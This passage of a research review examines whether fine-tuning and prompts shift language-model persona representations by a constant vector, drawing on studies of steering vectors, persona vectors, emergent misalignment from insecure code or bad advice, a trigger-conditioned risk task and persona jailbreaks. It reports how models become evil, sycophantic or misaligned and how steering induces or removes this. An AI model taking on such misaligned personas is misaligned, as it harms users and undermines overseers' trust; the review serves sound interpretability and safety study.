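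Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for constant vectors in copies of Gemma 3 12B fine-tuned on tasks that test out-of-context reasoning, where a model uses facts that its fine-tuning data only imply. In one task, they trained the model to always pick the riskier (or always the safer) of two options, without labeling them as risky or safe, and then asked about its attitude to risk. In another, they trained it on distances between "City 12345" and real cities, then asked for the hidden city's name. In a third, they trained it on inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name, then asked what the function did.

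Wang and colleagues trained a rank-64 LoRA on a single layer and recorded the vectors it added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The absolute cosines between these vectors were nearly all close to 1. This is a real finding, because a rank-64 LoRA could have added vectors in many different directions. But the absolute cosine is the same for b and −b and ignores length, so both updates in the two-token example would get a perfect score.

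Wang and colleagues ran a stricter test by replacing the LoRA with one fixed vector that had the common direction and the average length. On the function task, this worked about as well as the LoRA in early layers, but results varied more and generalization was worse. They also trained steering vectors from scratch, and these did as well as LoRA or better on the risk, city and function tasks.

However, they added the trained vector only to the last token before the answer on the risk task, and only to the tokens of the code name on the city and function tasks. The experiments therefore show that a constant vector is enough at those positions, but they don't show that the whole space shifts.

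A constant vector can also produce behavior that isn't constant. In a fourth task, the model had to choose risky options when a trigger phrase appeared and safe ones otherwise. A single vector, added to the last token whether or not the trigger was present, achieved this almost perfectly on new examples of the training task. When Wang and colleagues restored the last token's original attention queries, which determine what it looks for in earlier text, the effect disappeared. The vector had apparently made the last token attend to the trigger. So even if a persona appears only in some contexts, the underlying change at one layer could still be a translation. (Neither the vector nor LoRA taught the model to report that it had a trigger, so this task didn't show out-of-context reasoning.)

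### Many different vectors can suffice

Wang and colleagues trained vectors for the same function with five random seeds. The vectors had low cosine similarity with each other, so training did not converge on one particular vector. They also had low similarity with the obvious candidate, the mean activation on the function's real name minus the mean on its code name, although that vector worked too in early layers.

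*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) compared the mean shift that reinforcement learning caused in image generators with a vector fitted to reproduce the improvement. For a model trained on a measure of human preference, the mean shift had nearly the right direction but was too short. Once lengthened, it gained 1.231 points, compared with 1.416 for the fitted vector. For a model trained to draw legible text, the part of the fitted vector at right angles to the mean shift kept 96% of the gain. So a vector can reproduce most of what training achieved even if its direction is almost unrelated to the average change that training made. Language models may differ, but the same reasoning applies to them.

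Adding the mean shift at its measured length is sometimes not enough to reproduce what training does. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, found that the mean difference between a fine-tuned model and its base caused almost no misalignment when added at a few layers, unless they enlarged it. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, by contrast, adding the mean difference at one early layer was enough to make a model follow misleading cues.

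### Skills, assistants and values

Trained vectors can also replace much larger amounts of training. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, used reinforcement learning to teach four models mathematics in three ways. They trained either all the weights, a LoRA, or a single vector at the end of each layer with everything else frozen. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 8 billion weights. Accuracy on grade-school problems was:

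| Model | Before training | One vector per layer | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |

The vectors recovered 88% to 100% of the gain from training all the weights. On a harder set of problems, they scored higher than full training for Qwen2.5-1.5B (51.4% compared with 44.5%) and 2 to 5 points lower for the other three models.

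Sinii and colleagues conclude that the models could already reason and that training only amplified the ability. But some of the gain probably comes from learning the answer format. An answer counted only if the model put it in a marked box, which a base model is unlikely to do, so the scores near zero may largely reflect formatting. The vectors' success also doesn't make the overall change a translation, because later layers respond to the same vector differently depending on the input.

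*Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* applied a similar method to persona. It trained 36 vectors, one per layer, on ordinary assistant conversations and added them to Qwen3-4B-Base, which had no assistant training. The model then followed instructions and called itself an AI assistant. With three vectors per layer, it scored nearly as high as the official instruction-tuned version on 25 short tasks judged by another model. Its main weakness was failing to end its turns reliably. In the better runs, it usually managed six to eight exchanges before it started writing the user's lines as well.

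In most runs the vectors had lengths of about 0.5 or less, while the activations of the base and instruction-tuned models differed by hundreds. The author takes this as a sign of very different mechanisms. That may be right, but the comparison isn't fair, because each small vector changes what all the later layers add, so the total change in the steered model's activations could be far larger than any single vector. The training also penalized long vectors, and one of the best sets worked better at 1.5 times its trained length. A fair test would be to measure the total change in the steered model's activations and check how much of it matches the change from instruction tuning.

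Steering did much worse in an experiment on values. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models with LoRA to give the lowest rating to survey statements expressing one value, such as security or achievement. They asked the models to judge personal disputes from Reddit and measured how far the verdict probabilities moved in the expected direction. Fine-tuning moved them by an average of 5.08 points in Falcon3 7B, 10.58 in Llama 3.1 8B and 18.50 in Qwen3 8B. Steering vectors moved them by between −0.75 and 1.18 points.

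Nie and colleagues calculated these vectors from pairs of statements for and against each value, instead of training them. They also used the pairs to train LoRAs with direct preference optimization, which rewards a model for preferring one answer over another, and this moved the verdicts by only −3.59 to 1.13 points. Since changing the weights with the same pairs also failed, the pairs may have been a poor source of information about values. That explains the results better than the idea that values are too complicated for a single vector. A vector trained on the survey ratings would be a fairer test.

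### Persona vectors

Vectors calculated from contrasting texts have worked better for character traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) adopts a method that Chen and colleagues used in 2025 to extract what they called persona vectors:

1. Write instructions that tell the model to show a trait, and others that tell it to avoid the trait.
2. Collect answers to the same kinds of questions under both sets of instructions.
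3. Average the activations at one layer over the tokens of each answer.
4. Subtract the mean for answers without the trait from the mean for answers with it.

Chen and colleagues automated the process so that it needs only a trait's name and a short description. They focused on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts). Adding a trait's vector made the model show that trait.

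They then fine-tuned models on data that could change these traits, sometimes by accident. For example, training on wrong answers to math problems made a model more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination. Across the fine-tuned models, the change in a trait correlated strongly with how far the activations had shifted along that trait's vector. This correlation makes persona vectors useful for predicting behavior, but it is weak evidence for a translation because the shift measures only how far the mean moved along one chosen direction.

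Adding the vectors during training gave more informative results. When the evil vector was added while a model trained on bad data, the finished model was less evil than it would otherwise have been. The vector may have already supplied the shift needed to fit the data, so training changed the weights less in that direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes work by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Both results fit the idea that training makes up the difference between the shift needed to fit the data and the shift that steering supplies, although the second result comes from one training run per condition.

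But training can also produce the same behavior in other ways. Nadaf notes that when Chen and colleagues penalized movement along a trait's direction, the model learned the trait through different directions.

Persona vectors seem to exist well before fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted them from early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, and the vectors still changed the finished assistant's behavior. This makes it more plausible that fine-tuning uses existing directions, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning does so by adding a constant vector.

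### Do misaligned models share one direction?

Emergent misalignment is a useful test because very different training data can lead to similar behavior. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) builds on work by Soligo and colleagues (2025), who found similar directions in separately fine-tuned models. After Soligo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice, 18.8% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. At each layer, they subtracted the mean activation for aligned answers from the mean for misaligned answers. When they added the resulting vector to the original chat model at a single middle layer, up to 50% of its answers were misaligned.

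They also removed the direction from fine-tuned models. If d is the direction, scaled to length 1, removal replaces each activation h with

h − (d·h)d.

In a small medical fine-tune with nine rank-one LoRAs, removing each layer's own direction reduced misalignment from 11.25% to zero. Removing a direction taken from this model also reduced misalignment from 20.2% to 4.5% in a much larger fine-tune, trained on reckless advice about extreme sports.

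This is good evidence that the two models depend on a shared direction, d. But removing d sets every activation's component along it to 0, whether that component was 3 or 5, while reversing a translation would subtract the same amount from each. Removal would therefore work whether training had added the same amount to every activation or very different amounts.

The rank-one LoRAs suggest that the amounts do differ. Each adds a fixed vector b multiplied by a number that depends on the token. In the nine-adapter model, two adapters' multipliers were especially useful for telling harmful medical answers from other harmful answers. A classifier using all nine adapters' multipliers separated aligned from misaligned medical answers with 69% accuracy. The update therefore pushed toward misalignment in general, but also depended partly on the subject.

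Attention seems to produce part of the change too. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on medical, financial and sports advice. Attention is split into units called heads, and Haseeb and Tahir ranked each model's heads by how far they moved the activations toward that model's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with the original model's outputs for those heads reduced misalignment from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. Doing the same with random heads in the same layers gave rates of 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%.

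A head's output normally depends on the preceding text, so these heads may not be adding a constant vector. Haseeb and Tahir didn't measure how much the heads' contribution varied, and the test used only nine prompts. Still, when they swapped the shared heads' outputs between models, they recovered on average 59% to 119% of the original effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers. The models therefore seem to share part of the mechanism that produces the shift, as well as its direction.

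Other researchers compared vectors from six misaligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and reached a different conclusion, that misalignment has several independent mechanisms. Two models trained separately on bad medical advice had vectors with a cosine of 0.853, and the finance and sports vectors had a cosine of 0.746. But the medical vectors had little in common with the finance and sports vectors, or with those of two models trained on profane and malicious material. The average medical vector and the average vector of the profane and malicious models were 100.2 degrees apart.

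The profanity result hardly conflicts with the earlier work. Soligo and colleagues compared models trained on different kinds of bad advice, and a model that has learned to swear could well change differently. The separation of medical advice from finance and sports is harder to reconcile, because Nadaf found that in Qwen2.5-14B the shifts of the medical, finance and sports models had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random LoRAs. The difference between Llama and Qwen may be real, or it may come from the method, since the Llama vectors came from whichever layer worked best for each model.

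Cosines may also be the wrong test, since nearly perpendicular vectors can evidently affect the same behavior. Soligo and colleagues trained a single rank-one LoRA whose vector b caused misalignment, yet its cosine with their difference-in-means direction was only 0.04. The changes that the two vectors caused in later layers had a cosine of 0.42, so they had partly converged. In the Llama experiments, too, vectors from the profane and malicious models were 57% to 64% effective on the bad-advice models, although vectors from the bad-advice models were only 12% to 15% effective on the profane and malicious models.

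The Llama results are evidence against a single vector for all misalignment that one could measure once and subtract from any model. But none of the evidence here settles whether the change is a translation or a rotation, since each fine-tuned model could be a translation of its parent by a different vector.

### A persona subspace found before fine-tuning

Nadaf extracted directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the differences in activations came from the description of the speaker. For each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four main directions of these differences. The resulting subspaces, one per subject, overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale where identical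 subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008.

Nadaf then added a vector from the subspace to the original model, and separately removed the subspace from all activations while fine-tuning on bad advice:

| Condition | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Original model, vector added at increasing strengths | 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% |
| Fine-tuned normally | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuned with the subspace removed | 0.0% |
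| Fine-tuned with a random subspace removed | 27.5% |

Random vectors of the same length caused no misalignment. The table is strong evidence that adding a vector available before training is enough to cause misalignment, and that training cannot produce it without something in this subspace.

It is much weaker evidence that training simply adds the vector. At full strength, the steered model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one on seven of eight standard questions, by an average of 36 points. The better test is to remove the subspace from a model that has already become misaligned, and this eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, with a 95% interval from 17% to 52%. Most of the misalignment either didn't depend on the subspace or survived this way of removing it.

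Removing the subspace during training also prevented the model from learning the bad advice, and its score for following the narrow training fell from 0.902 to zero. The model may have lost the ability to represent a reckless speaker at all, which would be a less interesting reason for the lack of misalignment. The random subspace isn't a perfect control either, because it probably held a much smaller part of the activations.

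Removing the subspace from the weight updates instead of the activations left the share of misaligned answers almost unchanged, at 26.6% compared with 26.7% without the intervention. A weight update can change activations in other directions, and later layers can turn that change into movement along the persona directions. So even when a persona change looks like a shift at one layer, the weight updates need not have produced that shift directly.

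### What moves when the whole cast of roles moves

The most direct evidence on what training did comes from an August 2026 study that compared sets of roles before and after narrow fine-tuning. The researchers took misaligned versions of several Qwen, Llama and Gemma models and computed vectors for 48 to 200 roles in each model and its parent, much as Lu and colleagues had done. They also fine-tuned two controls that didn't become misaligned. One stayed coherent, while the other gave incoherent answers because of a mismatch in prompt format.

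Fine-tuning might make every role behave worse, in which case all the role vectors might move together. Or it might leave the roles unchanged and make the model more likely to slip into a bad one, in which case the default assistant's vector should move relative to the others.

A single mean shift accounted for most of the roles' squared movement, compared with about 1% if their movements were unrelated, and no role moved in the opposite direction. Emotion vectors also moved together, and their arrangement changed even less than the roles' did. In the Qwen models, steering against the roles' mean shift reduced misalignment. Of all the results so far, this comes closest to showing that training added a vector.

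However, the coherent, well-behaved control shifted too, so the mean shift is partly a general effect of narrow fine-tuning rather than a sign of misalignment. In Llama, steering against the mean shift failed, apparently because the shift didn't point along the difference between misaligned and aligned answers, so the largest part of a change in activations isn't necessarily the part that changes the persona.

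The method probably also overstates how much a single shift explains. Averaging over many answers removes prompt-specific differences, so a single shift would likely explain less of the change in individual activations. Each model also wrote its own answers. If fine-tuning made all the answers shorter or blunter, that difference would contribute to the shift, much as mismatched templates did in Nakamura's comparisons. The researchers also didn't fit a rotation, which could produce a large common shift too.

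The assistant's own movement shows that the translation isn't exact. Within each model family, models were more misaligned the further their assistant had moved past the typical role, away from the assistant end of the original axis. With only three to five fine-tuned models per family, this pattern was statistically significant only for Qwen. The axis from the other roles to the default assistant also tilted. Translating the whole space would have left this axis unchanged, but the tilt doesn't require a rotation, because it also occurs if the assistant and the other roles shift differently. The tilt isn't specific to misalignment, since the incoherent control's axis tilted as much as those of misaligned models, although the well-behaved control had the smallest tilt in its family.

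After the researchers subtracted the mean shift, the remaining movement still had structure. Its leading direction accounted for 17% to 54% of the squared movement that was left, compared with 1% to 3% for random noise. In every model, including the controls, the roles also spread over more dimensions after fine-tuning. Neither a shift nor a rotation can change how many dimensions a set of points occupies around its mean, so fine-tuning must also have rearranged the roles relative to one another.

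## What does persona training change that a single shift misses?

The role vectors moved largely together after fine-tuning, but each was an average over many answers, which can hide differences between statements. A probe gives a finer test because it scores each statement separately, and a single shift would change every score by the same amount.

Sturgeon and colleagues ran an experiment that allows this test. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers for each of 15 personas, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and an Athenian chronicler. They then measured how the truth scores of six kinds of statement had changed:

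| Kind of statement | Average change in truth score |
|---|---|
| Simple facts, true in any era | −2.55 |
| Obvious falsehoods | −2.11 |
| Falsehoods the persona would have rejected | −1.67 |
| Modern facts unknown in the persona's time | −1.18 |
| Facts accepted in the persona's time | −1.00 |
| Falsehoods the persona would have believed | −0.07 |

Nearly everything came to look less true except the falsehoods that the persona would have believed, such as the claim that an aether carries light waves. A single shift would have produced six equal numbers in this table. By the measure used for the role vectors, a common change accounts for about 76% of the squared movement.

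The table shows averages along one direction. It also mixes the effects of prompt and training, because the fine-tuned models also had a system prompt describing the persona. The choice of probe matters less, since the original probe and a retrained one ranked statements almost identically on the Darwin model, with a correlation of 0.99.

### The turned truth direction

Sturgeon and colleagues also studied three models that had become misaligned after training on bad medical advice. On open-ended questions, these models gave misaligned answers 6% to 12.6% of the time, and their parents never did. The researchers fitted a truth probe to each parent and each misaligned model, using 800 true and 800 false statements. They then rescaled each probe so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. The table gives the rise in score for false claims that deny historical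 atrocities:

| Model | Angle between the two probes | Rise on the retrained probe | Rise on the parent's probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70° (cosine 0.35) | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 61° (cosine 0.49) | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55° (cosine 0.58) | 0.29 | 0.48 |

The scores on the parent's probe are a control. Because the truth direction had turned, a retrained probe might have scored the claims as truer even if their activations had hardly moved. But the scores also rose on the parent's probe, whose direction and scale were fixed, and they rose more than on the retrained probe. The activations therefore moved along the original truth direction, and the direction also turned.

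The retrained probes give better evidence about the geometry. If training had translated every activation by the same vector, the retrained probe would have kept its direction and the rescaling would have canceled the shift. If training had rotated every activation, the probe would have rotated with them. Either change, or both together, would have produced a rise of about zero (though perhaps not exactly zero after a rotation, because the fitting procedure standardizes each coordinate separately). In Llama, ordinary factual falsehoods rose by only 0.01, but the claims denying atrocities rose by 0.29. Training therefore moved some claims relative to others, which no combination of a shift and a rotation can do.

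A Llama model trained on three harmful datasets gave misaligned answers 38% of the time. A common shift probably occurred in this model as well, because part of the rise on the truth scale also appeared in neutral claims.

The cosine of 0.97 for ordinary persona fine-tuning comes from layer 30 of Llama, while the misaligned Llama's 0.58 comes from layer 56. At layer 56, the persona models had an average cosine of 0.82, or 35 degrees, so the contrast with emergent misalignment remains but is much smaller.

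Sturgeon and colleagues also tried character training, a longer process that trains a model to prefer answers that fit a written description of a character, then fine-tunes it on the character's reflections about itself. This turned the truth direction by 66 degrees at layer 56, further than bad medical advice did. But it raised the relevant falsehoods less, by 0.12 or 0.20 depending on the layer, compared with 0.28 for emergent misalignment. The size of the turn therefore seems to be a poor guide to how much a model's representation of the facts has changed.

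The character-trained models also provide evidence against a pure shift. Sturgeon and colleagues measured how much more the further training had raised probe scores for falsehoods the persona believed than for falsehoods it would have rejected. At layer 56 of Llama, the difference was 0.04 on the parent model's probe, but 0.39 when they kept the probe's direction and reset its scale using the trained models' representations of true and false statements. A shift common to all statements cancels out of any difference between two scores, so resetting the scale could matter only because true and false statements had moved closer together along the old direction. A turn of the truth direction would reduce the distance between them in this way, whereas a common shift would leave it unchanged.

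### How low is a low cosine?

The angle between two fitted probes includes error from the fitting. Because Llama 3.3 70B's activations have 8,192 dimensions, many different directions can separate 1,600 statements, and a different sample would give a somewhat different probe.

Suppose each fitted probe is the model's real truth direction plus a random error. Let r be the typical cosine between two probes fitted to different samples from the same model, and let θ be the real angle between the truth directions of two models. If r is the same for both models and their errors are independent, the measured cosine is about

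r cos θ.

Without knowing r, we can't tell a large rotation from a noisy fit. A measured cosine of 0.58 implies a real rotation of 52 degrees if r is 0.95, but only 15 degrees if r is 0.6.

Sturgeon and colleagues don't report comparing probes refitted to the same model on different statements. They did use the same statements for parent and child, so some of the errors should cancel. The cosine of 0.97 for persona fine-tuning also shows that refitting after training doesn't by itself produce a large angle. But it doesn't show what happens to a fitted probe when the activations change a lot for reasons unrelated to truth. The turn under emergent misalignment is probably real, since it appeared in all three models, but its size is uncertain.

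Repeating the training with different random seeds gives another useful baseline. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on code with hidden security flaws and calculated a persona direction, the mean activation on misaligned answers minus the mean on aligned ones. Directions from two halves of the answers agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.98. But directions from models trained on the same data with different seeds had cosines of only 0.75 to 0.84, or angles of 33 to 41 degrees. So a cosine of 0.8 between the persona directions of two misaligned models would not be evidence that their training data had different effects.

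Even a real turn may have little effect on a probe. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied the probes unchanged to chat and reasoning models built from those base models. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. On the main test set, the probes' ranking score, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, changed by −0.011 to +0.027. In the reasoning models, the turn alone would have left 82% to 86% of the separation between the classes, but the original probes kept 88% to 98%. A probe loses less separation than the angle suggests when the direction turns partly toward dimensions that the probe gives little weight to.

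### Personas in fewer dimensions

A different kind of measurement avoids fitted directions altogether. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, gave 1,000 short persona descriptions to Qwen3-235B and recorded the activation at the end of each prompt. They did the same for a version fine-tuned on insecure code and for a control fine-tuned on secure code. At each layer they calculated the participation ratio,

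PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance of the persona activations along their i-th principal direction. If the variance is equal in k directions and zero in the rest, PR equals k. Two directions with equal variance give a PR of 2, but if one has three times the variance of the other, PR falls to 16/10 = 1.6.

Shifts and rotations leave these variances unchanged, and uniform scaling multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so none of these maps can change PR.

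At the final layer, PR was 10.5% lower in the insecure-code model than in the original, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than in the secure-code control. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two fine-tuned models differed by only about half a percentage point. The effect is concentrated near the output, where the activation at the end of a prompt is mostly used to predict the next token. A model that had learned to begin its answers in fewer ways might show the same drop without having lost any persona.

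Training on secure code also made the control model much less coherent. On open-ended questions, a judge scored the original model's coherence at 98.8 out of 100, the secure-code model's at 45.6 and the insecure-code model's at 51.2. Because each condition had only one training run and both runs damaged the model this badly, a 7-point difference at one layer is weak evidence for a collapse specific to misalignment.

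The behavioral evidence is stronger. Costa and Vicente asked models from four families to answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different personas. GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. In every family, repeated answers by the same persona also became less consistent, and more so after insecure code than secure code. But a large shift could also produce more extreme answers by pushing many activations toward the ends of the rating scale, without collapsing the space of personas.

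The finding also conflicts with the August 2026 comparison of role vectors, in which the roles spread over more dimensions after fine-tuning, not fewer. That study averaged activations over generated answers, while Costa and Vicente used activations from the end of the prompt. The two studies also used different models. Both results rule out a pure shift or rotation, but they don't settle whether harmful training increases or reduces the variety of personas.

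### The same data can produce different shifts

How a persona changes depends on the training method as well as the data. Drake and Eberstadt compared rank-32 LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same 6,000 examples of insecure code, using the same prompt format and number of steps. After LoRA, the chat version of Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time and the base version 1.8%. After full fine-tuning, the rate was at most 0.3%.

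LoRA and full fine-tuning also moved the chat model's mean activations in opposite directions along the persona axis. The cosine between the mean change and the persona direction was +0.17 for rank-one LoRA, +0.11 at rank 32 and +0.05 at rank 64, but −0.10 for full fine-tuning.

That reversal depends partly on which texts one measures. Drake and Eberstadt took these values from the same answers they had used to define the persona direction. On an independent set of answers, the LoRA models also moved slightly away from the misaligned persona, with cosines between −0.03 and −0.08, compared with −0.21 for full fine-tuning. Only the order of the methods was the same on both sets. A single added vector would have given the same mean change on both, so the change of sign suggests that the movement depends on the input.

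Full fine-tuning on secure code moved the chat model away from the persona almost as much as insecure code did, with average cosines of −0.065 and −0.073, so the backward movement isn't a response to harmful data either.

A cosine of 0.17 means that the persona direction accounts for only 3% of the squared length of the mean change, and a cosine of 0.10 means 1%. Far more of the change pointed back toward the base model. Its cosine with the axis from the base model to the chat model was between −0.75 and −0.80, which accounts for about 60% of the squared length. This held for both secure and insecure code and for every training method. Drake and Eberstadt trained without the chat format, which probably explains much of this shift toward the base model. Most of the mean change therefore had little to do with the misaligned persona, and adding the whole change to another model would add the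 unrelated parts too.

The persona direction alone has limits too. When Drake and Eberstadt added the direction from a LoRA model to the original chat model, none of its 800 answers to the standard questions was misaligned. Adding a persona vector of the same length made from the chat model raised the misalignment rate to 11.5%. In a fully fine-tuned model that gave bad medical advice, removing the model's own persona direction at the most effective layers roughly halved misalignment, from 21.4% to 9.8%.

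Drake and Eberstadt also confirmed with three seeds that steering the 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona during training makes it more misaligned. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the same steering raised misalignment from about 19% to 28%. Steering toward the persona during training did not produce the broad misalignment that the same direction can cause in a finished model. They conclude that the structure of the weight update matters, not just movement along one direction.

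These average changes show that a dataset has no single vector that predicts the effect of every training method, though any one fine-tune could still be a translation.

### The arrangement of traits stays stable

Harmful fine-tuning seems to leave some parts of the representation space almost unchanged. In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues mapped directions for personality traits, including the "Big Five", darker traits such as narcissism, and model-specific traits such as sycophancy. They found that the arrangement of these directions was highly stable between aligned models and versions of them corrupted by fine-tuning.

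Either a shift or a rotation would produce this result. A more informative finding is that vectors taken from the original chat model could control misalignment in the fine-tuned models without any adjustment. If fine-tuning had caused a large rotation of the whole space, the vectors would have had to be rotated first. The transfer therefore suggests that most directions stayed the same.

However, removing the "evil" direction raised the misalignment rate above 40%, while strengthening it lowered the rate below 3%, the reverse of what one might have expected. A direction can apparently keep its position relative to the other traits and still affect behavior in a way that doesn't match its name.

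Traits can stay stable even when the truth direction turns. A change confined to a few dimensions would turn any direction that depends heavily on them and leave the others unchanged. The methods also differ, since trait vectors are usually averages and the truth probes came from logistic regression.

Cosine similarity can also overstate how alike two directions are, because the dimensions in which activations vary most can dominate it. Drake and Eberstadt found a cosine of about 0.80 between the misaligned persona directions of the base and chat models. It fell to about 0.31 after they rescaled the space so that activations varied equally in every direction. The same rescaling reduced the cosine between models trained on bad financial advice and on bad sports advice from 0.57 to 0.04.

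*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) examined more directly how constant the change is by comparing the changes in activations on training prompts with those on evaluation prompts. The overlap was moderate to high, whereas it would be complete if fine-tuning added exactly one vector everywhere. The paper also found that a prompt's activations before fine-tuning could predict how aligned the answer would be afterward. A constant shift could produce this result by changing the answers only to prompts that were already close to getting a misaligned one, so the result doesn't show that training affects the activations of different prompts differently.

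### What a constant vector cannot do

There is also a limit that follows from the mathematics. In most current models, the MLP step calculates

y = W_d m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h).

The three W's are weight matrices, φ is a fixed nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* works out what happens when fine-tuning changes each matrix by a small amount. To first order, the output changes by

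ΔW_d m + W_d [φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)].

Now leave the weights alone and add a small vector δ to h instead. The output changes by

W_d [φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (W_g δ) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u δ)].

The bracketed parts match if W_g δ = ΔW_g h and W_u δ = ΔW_u h. When δ is constant, the left sides are the same for every input, but the right sides vary with h. A constant vector can therefore satisfy the equations only if ΔW_g h and ΔW_u h are nearly the same for all inputs, as they are for a LoRA update when the inputs' common mean dominates. The remaining term, ΔW_d m, also varies with the input. Adding a constant vector after the MLP instead of before it can make up for this term on average, but not for its variation across inputs.

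For example, a model that convincingly plays a historical persona such as Darwin should treat a claim about the aether differently from a claim Darwin would have rejected. A constant vector can't raise one claim relative to the other at the layer where it acts.

This limit applies only at that layer, because later layers are nonlinear. Suppose a later unit outputs max(0, x). Adding 1 to x changes the output by 1 when x is 2, but has no effect when x is −3. The shift's effect on behavior can therefore still depend on the input, as it did in the trigger task, provided the original model already distinguishes the inputs in a suitable way.

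The change a rotation makes depends on the activation, but only linearly. An experiment on ordinary tasks in Adila and Cooper's *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* suggests that this may not be enough either. For each input, they calculated the exact difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the original's. Adding these differences back reproduced the fine-tuned model perfectly. Replacing them with the best linear function of the activation matched the fine-tuned model no better than an existing linear steering method, and often slightly worse, even though the differences lay close to a small number of directions. A rotation could not have predicted the differences more accurately, because the change it makes, Rh − h, is itself a linear function of the activation h.

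Imitating a fine-tuned model's activations is a stricter goal than matching its performance. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, small adapters computed a different steering vector for each activation. They came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning's average accuracy, with 0.04% as many trained parameters. Apparently, many of the changes fine-tuning makes to the activations aren't needed to get the answers right.

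### A direct contest is still missing

No published study seems to have fitted both a shift and a Procrustes rotation to the same persona fine-tune and scored them on held-out prompts. Without that comparison, we can't tell what share of a persona change each one explains.

The closest experiment concerns changes of instruction, not training. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave six models the same texts or images under two different prompts, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" They fitted five maps from the activations under the first prompt to those under the second:

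1. a shift
2. a shift with a rotation and one overall scale factor
3. the same, but with a separate scale factor for each axis after the rotation
4. a full affine map
5. a small neural network.

They scored each map on texts or images not used to fit it. The score was 1 − E/E₀, where E is the map's squared error and E₀ is the error from leaving the activations unchanged.

The shift and the rotation with scaling together explained much of the change. Cheng and Kriegeskorte then replaced the activation at one layer with the mapped version and let the model continue. Both maps made the answers more like those under the second prompt. Only the affine map brought the activations close to the arrangement that the second prompt produced, and it improved the answers further. So the part of the change that a shift and a rotation missed was more than noise, since it affected what the models did.

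A persona fine-tune could behave differently, because training can alter every later layer, while a prompt does not change the weights. The same procedure would work for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version instead of comparing two prompts. A second version, fine-tuned from the same model on neutral data, would serve as the control.

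## Do personas set by a prompt or a language shift activations by a constant vector?

A prompt changes a model's persona without changing its weights. The weights in later layers can't have rotated to match, so any rotation of the activations changes what those layers compute and isn't just a change of coordinates. The same is true when a user switches from English to Swahili. Prompts also make testing easier, because one model can answer the same question with and without a persona.

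### How characters are arranged

The role vectors behind the Assistant Axis are the largest set of prompted persona vectors so far. Lu and colleagues extracted them from Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They separated answers that were fully in character from answers in which the model still called itself an AI, so one role could have two vectors, and each model had 377 to 463 in total. They then subtracted the mean and found the directions along which the vectors varied most. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variance, so hundreds of characters differ mainly along a few directions.

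The main direction had bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, the default assistant was 0.03 from the evaluator end, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearer end on the next nine directions. At the middle layer, the Assistant Axis had a cosine above 0.71 with the main direction.

Lu and colleagues steered the models by adding a vector along the axis at every token. When they steered away from the assistant, the models invented human names and birthplaces for themselves, and at higher strengths some of them wrote mystical prose. Steering toward the assistant made them less likely to give harmful answers to prompts that used a persona to get around their training. (Without steering, these prompts worked 65% to 89% of the time.)

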